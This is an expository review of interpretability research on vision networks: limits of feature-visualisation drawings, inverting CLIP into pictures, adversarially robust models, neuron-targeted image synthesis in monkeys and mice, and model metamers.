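Both units have their lowest activation, 0, at black and their highest, 1, at white, so their drawings are identical. A user who has only the drawings must make the same prediction for both units at $x = 0.8$, where the true values are 0.8 and 0.008. That prediction will be wrong by at least 0.396 for one of them. The user can't tell whether the activation is closer to the highest value or to the lowest.

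The general result concerns any rule for turning the two images and their activations into predictions. For every function $f$ in the classes it covers, there is another function $f'$ in the same class with the same extremes, for which the rule is somewhere wrong by at least

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Here $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest activations. A user who ignores the images and always guesses halfway between these two values is never wrong by more than $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. The images therefore don't improve the accuracy the user can guarantee.

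Classifiers A, B and C in the dumbbell example have the same problem, because they agree at the extremes but differ on a dumbbell by itself.

The result holds for neural networks, including those trained to minimise their errors on data. Knowing something about the function's general shape does not help much either. Both $f$ and $g$ consist of straight pieces, never fall as the pixel gets brighter, and bend only upwards, if at all. A user who knew all this still could not tell them apart. Geirhos and colleagues prove that none of these three properties alone makes reliable prediction possible.

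Two classes of function escape completely. A constant function has the same value everywhere, so its extremes give it away. A straight-line function of a single input also escapes, because two points determine a line. With even two inputs this no longer works. Suppose an image has pixels $a$ and $b$, and compare these two units:

$$0.9a + 0.1(1 - b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1a + 0.9(1 - b)$$

Both units have their highest activation, 1, when $a$ is white and $b$ is black, and their lowest, 0, when the colours are reversed. But when both pixels are white, the first unit has activation 0.9 and the second 0.1. The drawing shows which way to change each pixel, but not how much each pixel affects the activation. Geirhos and colleagues add that a prior in the search might restore the missing information for functions this simple. For example, a penalty on bright pixels can stop the search from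 brightening a pixel further than its weight justifies.

Users can partly avoid this problem if they know a limit on how quickly the activation can change. In the one-pixel example, $f$ rises by 1 per unit of brightness, while $g$ rises by 9.91 in its steep part. A user who knew that the limit was 1 could rule out every function except $f$, including $g$. If the limit is 2 or more, the user can't even be sure whether an activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range. A real classifier has many inputs and belongs to none of the classes of function that avoid the problem completely.

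### Guarantees and ordinary use

The theorem concerns what a drawing can guarantee, not what usually happens. Training might rarely produce units like $g$, in which case people would read the drawings correctly most of the time. Geirhos and colleagues discuss this objection and answer that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn, but they leave open how often it does.

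In Borowski and colleagues' test, people were right 82% of the time with drawings, so their readings were evidently useful for the units tested. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a reading to fit a particular unit. But for each unit that a reading fits, there is a possible unit with the same drawing that it doesn't fit, and the user can't tell from the drawing which one they have. The participants also had an easier task than the one in the theorem, because they only had to tell very high activations from very low ones.

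Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs of which units are easier to interpret. They took results for 84 units from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* and measured how sharply the search changed direction between steps. People did better with units whose search began in a nearly straight line (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the scores). But this relationship appeared only in the first few steps, and a different measure, based on the whole path, showed none. The researchers call this preliminary evidence.

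Another reply is that practitioners seldom rely on a drawing alone. They also look at photographs that activate the unit, as *Feature Visualization* did with the unit that turned out to respond to dog-like fur. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always doing so. But the theorem also extends to the most strongly activating photographs, since they too come only from the top of the unit's activation range. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, five photographs with four drawings helped people no more than nine photographs or nine drawings. Adding photographs that activate the unit moderately, or changing a photograph and measuring the effect, should help more, because both give information about the range between the extremes.

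*Don't trust your eyes* recommends using drawings for exploratory work but not for confirmatory work. Many people who make drawings could accept that, so the disagreement is smaller than the title suggests. The dumbbell drawings were useful for exploration because they suggested a hypothesis about arms. An outside auditor has a further reason for caution, because Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone who can alter a network can also alter its drawings while leaving its answers on photographs almost unchanged.

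### Newer methods

Geirhos and colleagues asked researchers who propose new drawing methods to run the check on them. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) instead compares drawings from several trained models with drawings from a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of control, but it doesn't show whether photographs activate the same units in the same way as the drawings do.

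*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualisation to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. A feature may be active at only some of the generator's steps, so the researcher also has to choose a step. The paper looks for steps at which the feature is often among the most active. This is only a rough guide, because one feature gave its strongest picture at a peak where it was less active. As a sanity check, the paper reports drawings for early layers, made with a simple version of the method from five random starts. They were clear and looked like the familiar drawings from image classifiers. This checks whether the method works at all, unlike Geirhos and colleagues' comparison with natural images.

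In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) search for an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of real photographs, instead of one that produces the highest activation. To draw a class, they take 50 random training photographs of it. For each unit in the chosen layers, they sort the activations from all positions in each photograph by size, then average the values at each rank across the photographs. The search then pushes the drawing's activations towards these averages while keeping their order.

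Suppose a unit has activations of 9, 0 and 1 at three positions in the drawing, and the sorted averages for the photographs are 4, 2 and 0. The search will push the 9 down toward 4, push the 1 up toward 2, and leave the 0 alone. Older methods would have pushed the 9 higher. The new aim also discourages drawings that repeat the same pattern all over the picture, since these produce more high activations than photographs normally do.

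The resulting pictures are much easier to recognise. Görgün and colleagues made drawings for a classifier called ResNet50, which assigned 99.9% of the VITAL drawings to the intended class, but only 21.3% of those made by the method of *Feature Visualization* and 29.4% of those made by MACO. (Both methods describe a picture as a sum of waves, but MACO fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of photographs, so the search can only shift the waves.) Görgün and colleagues suggest that the drawings made by the older methods contain irrelevant features that mislead the classifier. A separate model that was not used in the search recognised 66.6% of the VITAL drawings and 69.1% of real photographs, but only 6.7% of the drawings made by the *Feature Visualization* method.

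They also showed drawings to 58 people, who rated the VITAL ones higher. When participants named what they saw without knowing the class, they came closer to the right word with VITAL than with the other methods. These results show that people can tell which class a drawing represents, but a photograph of a dumbbell would do even better on such a test and reveal nothing about what the classifier uses.

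Görgün and colleagues don't cite *Don't trust your eyes*, and their main results don't include the kind of comparison it proposes, so we don't know whether VITAL would pass that test. The closest they come is comparing drawings and photographs of five dog breeds in the layer just before the output. The VITAL drawings fell in the middle of the right groups, but this is late in the network, where Geirhos and colleagues found more similarity for ordinary drawings too. VITAL would probably also do better than older methods in earlier layers, since it is designed to match activations there. Because of that matching, passing would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that never used the photographs' activations.

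The reference photographs can also bring back the original problem with the dumbbell. If all 50 showed an arm, the search would favour a drawing with an arm whether or not the classifier used it. Görgün and colleagues partly address this by weighting each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit they want to draw. They use these weights for units inside the network, where background such as grass would otherwise get into the drawings. For whole classes they normally leave the weights out, because they make the drawings harder for people to understand. A drawing of the class "agaric" shows a whole mushroom without the weights, but with them it shows mostly the cap and the colour of the spores, which Görgün and colleagues take to be what the classifier uses.

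## A model that matches pictures to captions, used to make pictures

A search with GoogLeNet can only produce pictures of the thousand classes it was trained to recognise. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well any picture matches any caption, so a researcher can search for the picture that best fits "a volcanic eruption in Iceland" or "a worried person". CLIP is a discriminative model, trained to tell things apart rather than produce them. But in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) got recognisable pictures from it without changing its weights, and concluded that discriminative models have hidden generative capabilities.

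### How CLIP scores a match

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which in the versions Fort and Whitaker used is a list of 512 numbers. The text encoder turns a caption into another list of the same length. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and a picture's embedding was (3, 4). A caption with the embedding (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and a caption with the embedding (4, −3) would score 0.

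*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training the model on 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. At each step, the training program took a batch of 32,768 pairs, scored every picture against every caption, and adjusted the weights so that the right pairs scored higher and the wrong ones lower. Each step therefore involved about a billion scores, nearly all for wrong pairs.

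This training rewards only what helps tell the right caption from the others in the batch. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, searched for a picture to fit "A big dog chasing a small kitten" and got a big kitten chasing a small dog. They took this as a sign that CLIP treats a caption more like a set of words than a sentence. That would make sense, since a batch would seldom contain the same caption with the animals swapped.

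### Noise with a near-perfect score

The simplest way to invert CLIP is to use activation maximisation, without a prior, to increase the cosine similarity between a picture's embedding and a caption's. Fort and Whitaker report that the picture's embedding can match the target almost exactly while people see only noise.

Such adversarial patterns were already known from image classifiers. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced unrecognisable images that classifiers labelled with 99.99% confidence, including white static labelled as a lion. They found such images both by following the gradient and by using an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that raise the score. The gradient alone therefore can't explain why the classifiers were fooled.

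One explanation is that these images are so unlike the training photographs that the classifier's scores for them are arbitrary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues instead that the patterns are features that help to predict the right label, although people don't use them. Fort and Whitaker adopt this view for CLIP.

Suppose photographers take most pictures of lions through long lenses, which leave a faint grain that nobody notices. A classifier that treats this grain as evidence of a lion will do better on new photographs of lions. A search can then get a high lion score by filling the picture with grain. People will see noise, but it accurately reflects something the classifier learned. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a researcher who adds a prior until a lion appears is hiding some of the features the classifier uses and keeping the ones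 that people use too, not simply correcting a mistake.

### Building the picture from coarse and fine layers

Direct Ascent Synthesis writes the picture $I$ as a sum of layers $P_r$ of different sizes, from a single pixel to 224 by 224:

$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

The program enlarges every layer to full size and adds them up. The function tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1, which is then rescaled so that every pixel value lies between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The search then adjusts all the layers at once.

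A row of four pixels shows why this helps. Suppose the row is the sum of three layers with one, two and four pixels, ignoring the tanh. The gradient for a pixel in a coarse layer is the sum of the gradients for the pixels it covers. If brightening any pixel in the row would raise the score equally, the finest layer adds 1 unit to each pixel, the middle layer adds 2 and the coarsest adds 4. If the score would instead rise when neighbouring pixels become alternately brighter and darker, the gradients cancel in the two coarser layers and only the finest changes.

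| Change that would raise the score | Size of one step, pixels alone | Size of one step, sum of layers |
|---|---|---|
| All four pixels brighter | 1 | 7 |
| Left half brighter, right half darker | 1 | 3 |
| Pixels alternately brighter and darker | 1 | 1 |

The finest layer alone could still produce any picture, including static, so this prior doesn't rule anything out. It makes coarse patterns grow faster than fine ones, and Fort and Whitaker stop the search after only 100 steps.

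At each step, the method makes 32 copies of the picture, shifts each copy by up to 56 pixels horizontally and vertically, and adds random noise. It scores the copies with three CLIP models, one from OpenAI and two open-source versions trained on different data, and combines the gradients. A single model is enough, though three give marginally better pictures. The search takes seconds on one graphics processor.

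They printed three pictures to show what each part does. Changing the pixels directly produced an adversarial pattern. Adding the shifted copies and the extra models produced some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the layers produced a natural-looking picture. They report no scores for this comparison, and it doesn't include a picture made with the layers but without the shifts and noise, which they say are crucial.

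Fort and Whitaker also point out that the strength of coarse and fine detail in one of their pictures follows the same law as in natural images. But the layers bias the picture toward coarse detail whichever model scores it, so this is weak evidence about CLIP.

Their taste also affected the results. Along with the main caption, they used extra captions with positive or negative weights. A positive weight on "octane render, unreal engine, ray tracing, volumetric lighting" made the pictures look more polished. A negative weight on "Optical Character Recognition" kept the search from spelling out the caption in the picture. Evidently CLIP can match a caption well to a picture of its written words, though the finished pictures don't show this.

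### How much comes from the prior

Like CaffeNet, CLIP discards most of its input. It reduces the 150,528 values of a colour picture to 512, so there are at least 150,016 independent directions in which a very small change to the pixels hardly affects the embedding. The starting image, the prior and the random shifts have to determine the picture's position along these directions.

Fort and Whitaker also used the embedding of an existing picture as the target. Their reconstructions recovered the main objects, colours and layout, but the details varied. They call this impressive given the reduction of about 300 to 1, but the embedding's 512 numbers, at 32 bits each, take up 2,048 bytes. That is about the size of a small compressed thumbnail, so we would expect the embedding to have room for the colours and layout.

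Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, show how much an untrained network can contribute as a prior. They took an image-generating network with random weights, gave it a fixed input of random noise, and adjusted its weights until its output matched a single damaged picture. The network could eventually reproduce almost any picture, but it fitted natural images much faster than static. When the picture was damaged by JPEG compression, the network's output was mostly free of the damage after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps it had copied the damage too. As with Fort and Whitaker's layers, the prior makes some pictures quicker to reach, so the result depends heavily on when the researcher stops.

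They also tested the network on enlarging small pictures fourfold, and measured in decibels how close the results were to the originals, with higher scores meaning closer. On one standard set, ordinary interpolation scored 28.43, the untrained network 29.90, and a network trained on many photographs 32.10. The untrained network's design thus accounted for about 40% of the trained network's improvement over interpolation.

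Ulyanov and colleagues then used this prior to invert AlexNet, a trained classifier. Like Mahendran and Vedaldi, they searched for pictures that reproduced a photograph's activations. In the deeper layers, a simple smoothness penalty gave noisy pictures, while the untrained generator often gave recognisable ones. The classifier and the target activations were the same in both cases, so the difference in clarity came entirely from the prior.

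*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) trained a diffusion model to turn CLIP's image embeddings back into pictures. These pictures help show which features CLIP keeps, but the diffusion model can also add details that it learned from photographs and that are not in the embeddings.

Researchers have also inverted untrained networks. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) found that pictures reconstructed from copies of VGG, an image classifier, with random weights were closer to the originals than those reconstructed from the trained version. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) also got better reconstructions from random VGG, especially in the deeper layers, though training made very little difference for AlexNet. It suggests that the trained VGG discards detail it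 doesn't need for classification.

A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned much about pictures. The same applies to Fort and Whitaker's reconstructions, although the random networks in these experiments were quite different from CLIP and the reconstructions used different layers.

### What training must have supplied

The pictures made from captions are better evidence. Neither the layers nor the random shifts contain information about volcanoes, and in a CLIP with random weights, the embedding of the word "volcano" would have no particular relation to the embedding of a picture of one. If a search for "volcano" produces a mountain with a plume of smoke, CLIP must have learned the connection. Fort and Whitaker report no run with random weights. Such a run would show how much of the natural look, including soft patches of colour and plausible shading, remains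 without any learning.

Kazemi and colleagues used the same search to compare CLIP models trained on different data. The search included random changes of position and colour, a smoothness penalty, and a picture that grew from 64 to 224 pixels across. A model trained on 400 million pairs gave much better pictures than models of the same type trained on 12 or 15 million. The prior can't explain the difference, because the search was the same for each model, but they judged the pictures by eye, and the training sets differed in more than size.

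They also counted how many pictures an automatic filter flagged as sexual. When the caption was one actress's name, the filter flagged 94 out of 100 pictures from OpenAI's model, compared with 43 and 53 from models of the same design trained on two public collections. Here too the models' training is the likely cause. Kazemi and colleagues infer that OpenAI's undisclosed training data probably contained a lot of sexual material.

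For the caption "A successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98 of 100 pictures as showing a man. That count doesn't measure how strongly CLIP associates success with men, because searching for the highest score can turn a slight preference into near-unanimity. Suppose a picture of a male student scores 0.31 and an equally good picture of a female student scores 0.30. A search that can easily move from one to the other will end with a man almost every time. Kazemi and colleagues warn that what they found may not appear when people use CLIP in the ordinary way. To measure the preference, a researcher could compare CLIP's scores for photographs of male and female students.

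So CLIP's weights hold a good deal of information about what things look like, but "generative capabilities" is a stronger claim. A generative model learns to produce pictures roughly as varied as its training data, whereas CLIP only scores finished pictures, and a separate search program produces them. Fort and Whitaker got different pictures from repeated runs on the same caption, but they show only four examples for each of two captions and don't compare the variety of these pictures with that of real photographs.

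They also found some CLIP models particularly bad at making pictures, for no obvious reason, and they don't name them. This fits poorly with their conclusion that all discriminative models contain the seeds of generation. Those models may have learned less about the appearance of things, or the prior may not have suited them, and we can't determine which from a failed search.

### Models trained to resist adversarial patterns

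Another way to get natural-looking pictures is to change the model's training instead of the search. In adversarial training, the program finds the tiny change to each training picture that worsens the model's answer the most, then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered picture right. A feature that a tiny change can reverse, such as the faint grain in the lion example, becomes much less useful to the model.

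*CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) reports that when a researcher changes a photograph to raise a classifier's score for some class, the changes look meaningless with an ordinary classifier but resemble the class with a robust one, meaning one trained in this way. Santurkar and colleagues used this effect to make pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). Engstrom and colleagues put the idea in the title of their 2019 paper, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*.

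Ganz and Elad then applied adversarial training to CLIP. They kept the text encoder fixed and briefly retrained the image encoder on pictures with tiny changes, averaging about 1/255 of the range from black to white. Unlike ordinary CLIP's gradients, the retrained model's gradients had a recognisable connection with the caption.

They tested both models with CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts a set of curves until the drawing matches a caption. For each of 100 captions, they made one drawing with each model, then asked two other CLIP models to pick the right caption from the 100. They ran the test with and without the randomly altered copies of the drawing that CLIPDraw normally uses to avoid adversarial patterns.

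| Altered copies | Model used for drawing | Right caption, first judge | Right caption, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Ordinary CLIP | 2% | 1% |
| No | Robust CLIP | 19% | 32% |
| Yes | Ordinary CLIP | 31% | 70% |
| Yes | Robust CLIP | 52% | 72% |

Without the copies, drawings from ordinary CLIP were no better than chance, even though curves can't produce static as easily as pixels can. Robust training and the copies each helped a lot, but combining them added little by the second judge's measure.

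*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports much the same for searches that change pixels. Starting from random images, robust CLIP models produced rich pictures of what the captions described, while ordinary ones produced noise. When the search used many altered copies of the image, ordinary models could also produce meaningful pictures, but those from the robust models were clearly better.

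The same search gave noise or pictures depending on how the model was trained, which suggests that the search is not the only cause of the noise. Fort and Whitaker put more weight on the search, suggesting that adversarial patterns may be a symptom of ignoring the structure of natural images. The view of Ilyas and colleagues explains why the search and the training both matter. A model uses some features that people recognise and some that they don't, and a researcher can suppress the second kind in either the search or training.

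The robust model's pictures are only indirect evidence about ordinary CLIP, because retraining changed the model. But Ganz and Elad's retraining was short and used a low learning rate, so it seems unlikely to have taught the image encoder from scratch what so many things look like. More likely, it made existing information easier to reach.

### Later searches

*Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) also makes pictures with CLIP's original weights, but uses a different prior. The search adjusts a small network that represents the picture, with coarse and fine detail assigned to different layers. It begins from an adversarially robust starting point and corrects for differences between text and image embeddings. The success of a second prior suggests that the pictures don't depend on one particular way of adding up layers, though both priors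 favour building a picture from coarse to fine.

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, applied Direct Ascent Synthesis to Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts pictures. Fort is a co-author, so this isn't an independent test of his method. They fed in a word such as "Jupiter", recorded the model's activations in one layer, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Then they searched for a picture whose activations in the same layer pointed in the same direction. Earlier studies had found that words and pictures produce similar activations only from the middle layers onwards.

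The researchers asked GPT-5 what each picture showed, telling it the category, such as "animal" or "season". For the first layer, it recognised about half the animals and activities and about 70% of the seasons, though seasons are easier to guess because there are only four. Without the category, it reliably recognised only animals. It recognised almost no famous people in any layer. Some pictures contained the written word instead of the object, which also happens in pictures made with CLIP unless the method discourages it.

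Wybitul and colleagues reason that if a second model recognises a picture, the picture can't be just a quirk of the first. But they admit that people wouldn't easily recognise many of the pictures, and Fort and Whitaker mention adversarial images that also fool GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. If adversarial patterns are useful features that people don't use, several models may well learn the same ones. GPT-5's answers are evidence that Gemma connects the word with something in the picture, but it may not be something a person would call Jupiter.

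They also checked this with natural inputs, comparing the activations for the words "apple" and "orange" with those for 100 photographs of each fruit. In the early and late layers, each word was closer to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. In the middle layers, roughly 15 to 22, both words were closer to white noise than to any of the photographs. The search had also mostly failed to produce recognisable pictures in the two layers they tested from that range. A second model, InternVL 3, showed neither problem. The check with photographs supports the main finding for these two words, and it doesn't depend on a search or on GPT-5's judgement.

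## Images computed from a vision model and tested on brains

Most of the checks so far compared a picture with the network it came from, or asked people or other networks what it showed. Neuroscientists have a harder test, in which they treat a classifier as a model of the visual part of the brain, compute a picture that should make a chosen neuron fire strongly, and show it to an animal. The prediction could easily be wrong, because the classifier learned from labelled photographs and not from the neuron.

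Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) ran this test on monkeys in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*. They recorded from V4, an area partway along the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that handles object recognition. The stream runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which implanted electrodes can count. One electrode often picks up several neighbouring neurons, so researchers usually speak of recording sites rather than individual neurons.

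### Fitting a classifier to neurons

The units in a classifier don't match particular neurons in a monkey, so researchers have to work out how the two relate. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses recordings by Bashivan and colleagues, reports that they built a model to predict each recording site's response from the activations inside AlexNet. The recordings come from three monkeys and give each site's average firing between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, over 31 to 51 showings.

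Regression is a simple way to build such a model. Suppose two AlexNet units have activations of (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) for three photographs, and a site fires 20, 6 and 16 spikes per second in response to them. Multiplying the first activation by 5 and the second by 3, then adding the results, gives the site's firing rate for all three photographs. The same formula predicts its firing rate for any other picture. Activation maximisation works on this prediction just as it does on a flamingo score.

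Some of the computed pictures were meant to drive one site as hard as possible, and they made the targeted sites fire more than they do naturally. Others were meant to control many sites independently, for example by exciting one and keeping its neighbours quiet. Bashivan and colleagues call their degree of control unprecedented but "not yet perfect". Some of the difficulty may lie in the brain, because no picture will excite only one of two sites that respond to nearly the same features.

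These recordings used 640 naturalistic greyscale images, each showing one of 64 computer-rendered objects on a random natural background. That is a narrow sample of what a monkey might see, and a wider one might include images that excite the sites more. One of the researchers told MIT News that the model is useful for this purpose whether or not anyone understands how it works. That description fits the result, which shows that the model predicts well but doesn't explain why.

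### Letting the neuron guide the search

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched for images that made a neuron fire by recording from the neuron itself, without a model of it. They used a generator, trained on more than a million photographs, that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They showed a monkey 40 random textures and counted the spikes of a neuron in IT. They kept the ten lists that had produced the most firing, made 30 new ones by mixing and randomly altering the old ones, and repeated this for up to 250 generations. A session took one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep looking at the screen. Nguyen and colleagues had used the same kind of search to fool classifiers, but here the images were scored by the firing of a living neuron.

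They first tried the method on CaffeNet, where the evolved images often activated a unit more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs did. They then ran 46 experiments on six monkeys. Firing in response to the evolved images rose significantly in 45 experiments, but the strongest response to an evolved image differed significantly from the strongest response to a natural image in only 25. The evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of those.

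The pictures evolved for one neuron looked much the same on three different days, each showing a brown object topped by a smaller pinkish or brown patch with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, the neuron fired most for the faces and torsos of monkeys. A viewer who knows this will probably see a monkey in the brown object. To test such resemblances without relying on the viewer, Ponce and colleagues used AlexNet's activations to find photographs that were similar to an evolved picture, unrelated to it, or as different as possible. In three monkeys, neurons fired more for the similar photographs than for the other two kinds, and more still for the evolved pictures.

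The evolved pictures also excited neurons more than pictures optimised through network models did. The classifier's predictions are evidently good enough to find strong stimuli, but not necessarily the strongest.

### A network trained on the neurons themselves

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, also used a network, but trained it on the neurons' responses instead of photo labels. On the first day they showed a mouse 5,100 natural images and recorded from more than 2,000 neurons in V1. Overnight they trained the network to predict the responses and computed the picture that should excite each of 150 neurons most. Over the following days they showed these pictures to the same neurons. They did this with five mice.

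Textbooks describe V1 neurons as detectors of oriented edges, which respond best to a Gabor patch, a small patch of blurred stripes. Many of the computed pictures instead had sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. The table shows how many neurons responded more strongly to their computed picture than to an alternative. The first row covers all five mice and the others cover one.

| Alternative picture | Neurons | Preferred the computed picture | Significantly | Significantly preferred the alternative |
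|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best picture from a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural image, cropped to match | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same natural image, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

If the neurons had no preference, about four of 150 would pass the significance test in each direction by chance. The 52 neurons in the third row far exceed that, and even the 11 suggest that a few did prefer the photograph. Walker and colleagues had chosen neurons that responded reliably and that the network already predicted fairly well, so the results might be weaker in other neurons. Still, the inversion led to a testable claim that differed from the textbook, and it held in most of these neurons.

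*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* extends the approach to both ends of a neuron's response range. It uses network models of neurons in macaque V1 and V4 to compute the images that should excite each neuron most and least. It also ranks over a million naturalistic images by their predicted effect, which covers the middle of the range too.

### What the generator contributes

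The generator in Ponce's method acts as a strong prior. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured its effect by letting the same neurons guide two generators at once. DeePSim, which Ponce had used before, produces textures and loose shapes. BigGAN produces realistic pictures of whole objects, and tends to do so even when used to reproduce a photograph of something else.

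A search counted as successful if the neuron's firing rose significantly. In V1, all ten searches succeeded with DeePSim and none with BigGAN. In V4, 37 of 38 succeeded with DeePSim and 20 with BigGAN. In the posterior part of IT, where neurons respond to more complex features, the two were almost equal, at 67 and 65 out of 106. A researcher who had only BigGAN might have concluded that V1 neurons can't guide a search.

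Even when both searches succeeded, the pictures could look very different. For one site in IT, the BigGAN search produced a bird-like creature on grass and the DeePSim search produced a brown curved surface, and the site fired about equally for both. The pictures shared a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the first. Across sites, the regions most closely associated with a neuron's firing overlapped more between its own two pictures than between pictures from different neurons. Much of what people notice in the bird picture may therefore have nothing to do with the neuron's firing.

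*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* describes NeuroGen, which connects the image generator BigGAN to a model of the human visual system. NeuroGen first picks the ImageNet classes with the best predicted responses and then adjusts the details, so each image starts out as a picture of an ImageNet object.

### Different pictures that a network treats as the same

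The searches described so far looked for pictures that raise one number. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked instead for model metamers. In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't distinguish, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in some layer of a network as a natural image or sound does.

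To make one, Feather and colleagues recorded a photograph's activations $A$ in the chosen layer. They started from white noise and changed it over 24,000 steps to reduce the relative difference between $A$ and the noise image's own activations $A'$:

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

For example, if $A$ is (3, 4) and $A'$ is (3, 3), the difference is 1/5. Each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers, so two inputs that match in the chosen layer also match in all later ones and get the same label. Mahendran and Vedaldi had inverted networks in much the same way, but Feather and colleagues left out the prior because it would have hidden any mismatch with human vision.

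The researchers kept a metamer only if the network classified it the same way as the original photograph and its activations matched the original's much more closely than the activations of two random training examples match each other. If people are insensitive to the same differences as the network, they should recognise a metamer of a dog photograph as a dog, even if they can tell the two images apart.

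The researchers made metamers of 400 photographs. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. People in an earlier laboratory test categorized about 89% of ordinary photographs correctly. For sounds, participants heard two seconds of speech and identified the middle word from a list of 793.

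Metamers from the early layers mostly looked like the original photographs, and people recognised them easily. People's accuracy fell from layer to layer and was close to chance in the last ones, where many of the metamers looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks, including five trained on larger datasets. At the late layers, even people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. The networks recognised the metamers as well as they recognised the photographs. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave the same result, and their late metamers sounded like noise.

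Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late metamers of a standard network, and the metamers that were hard for people were generally hard for other networks too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. This is some evidence against the idea that the noise-like pictures keep useful features that networks share but people don't see. If they did, other networks should have recognised more of them.

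### What changed with training

Training without labels made little difference. Feather and colleagues tested four networks that had learned to give similar activations to altered versions of the same photograph, and people still couldn't recognise metamers made from the networks' late layers. Training networks on stylised pictures, which makes them rely more on shape and less on texture, didn't help either.

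People recognised the metamers of every adversarially trained vision network significantly better than those of the standard one, while training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. Adding a smoothness prior to the search for a standard network's metamers also helped, but less. This fits the results with CLIP, where robust training and a better search each improved the pictures. The metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs, and the test was easy to do well on, because a participant can sometimes pick the right one of 16 categories from a badly distorted picture.

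For the networks that recognise speech, adversarial changes to the sound wave helped in most cases, but changes to the cochleagram, a representation of the sound modelled on the output of the inner ear, helped more.

Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a network resists adversarial patterns and how recognisable its metamers are. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution, and the other began with a stage modelled on V1. The first had much more recognisable metamers, mainly in the middle layers. Adversarial training evidently helps make metamers recognisable, but robustness alone doesn't explain why.

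### How both results can be true

The networks that failed this test were among the best available models of the visual cortex. Three of the first five that Feather and colleagues tested ranked first, second and fourth on a standard measure of how well models predict neurons' responses. Across 26 vision networks, scores on that measure did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the metamers.

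A small example shows how a network can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose pictures have only two features, $a$ and $b$, and a layer of the network keeps only their sum. One neuron fires at $20(a + b)$ spikes per second, and another at $20 + 20(a - b)$.

| Picture (a, b) | Network's activation | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 20 | 40 |
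| (0, 1) | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 40 | 20 |

The network predicts the first neuron perfectly, and a search for the picture that excites it most correctly finds (1, 1). But (1, 0) and (0, 1) are metamers for the network, while an animal that uses both neurons can easily tell them apart. If the two features always occur together in photographs, researchers will see only the first and last rows. The second neuron then fires at a steady 20, which is easy to predict, and nobody will notice that the network lacks the information. A search that starts from noise can reveal the gap because it can reach combinations that don't occur in photographs.

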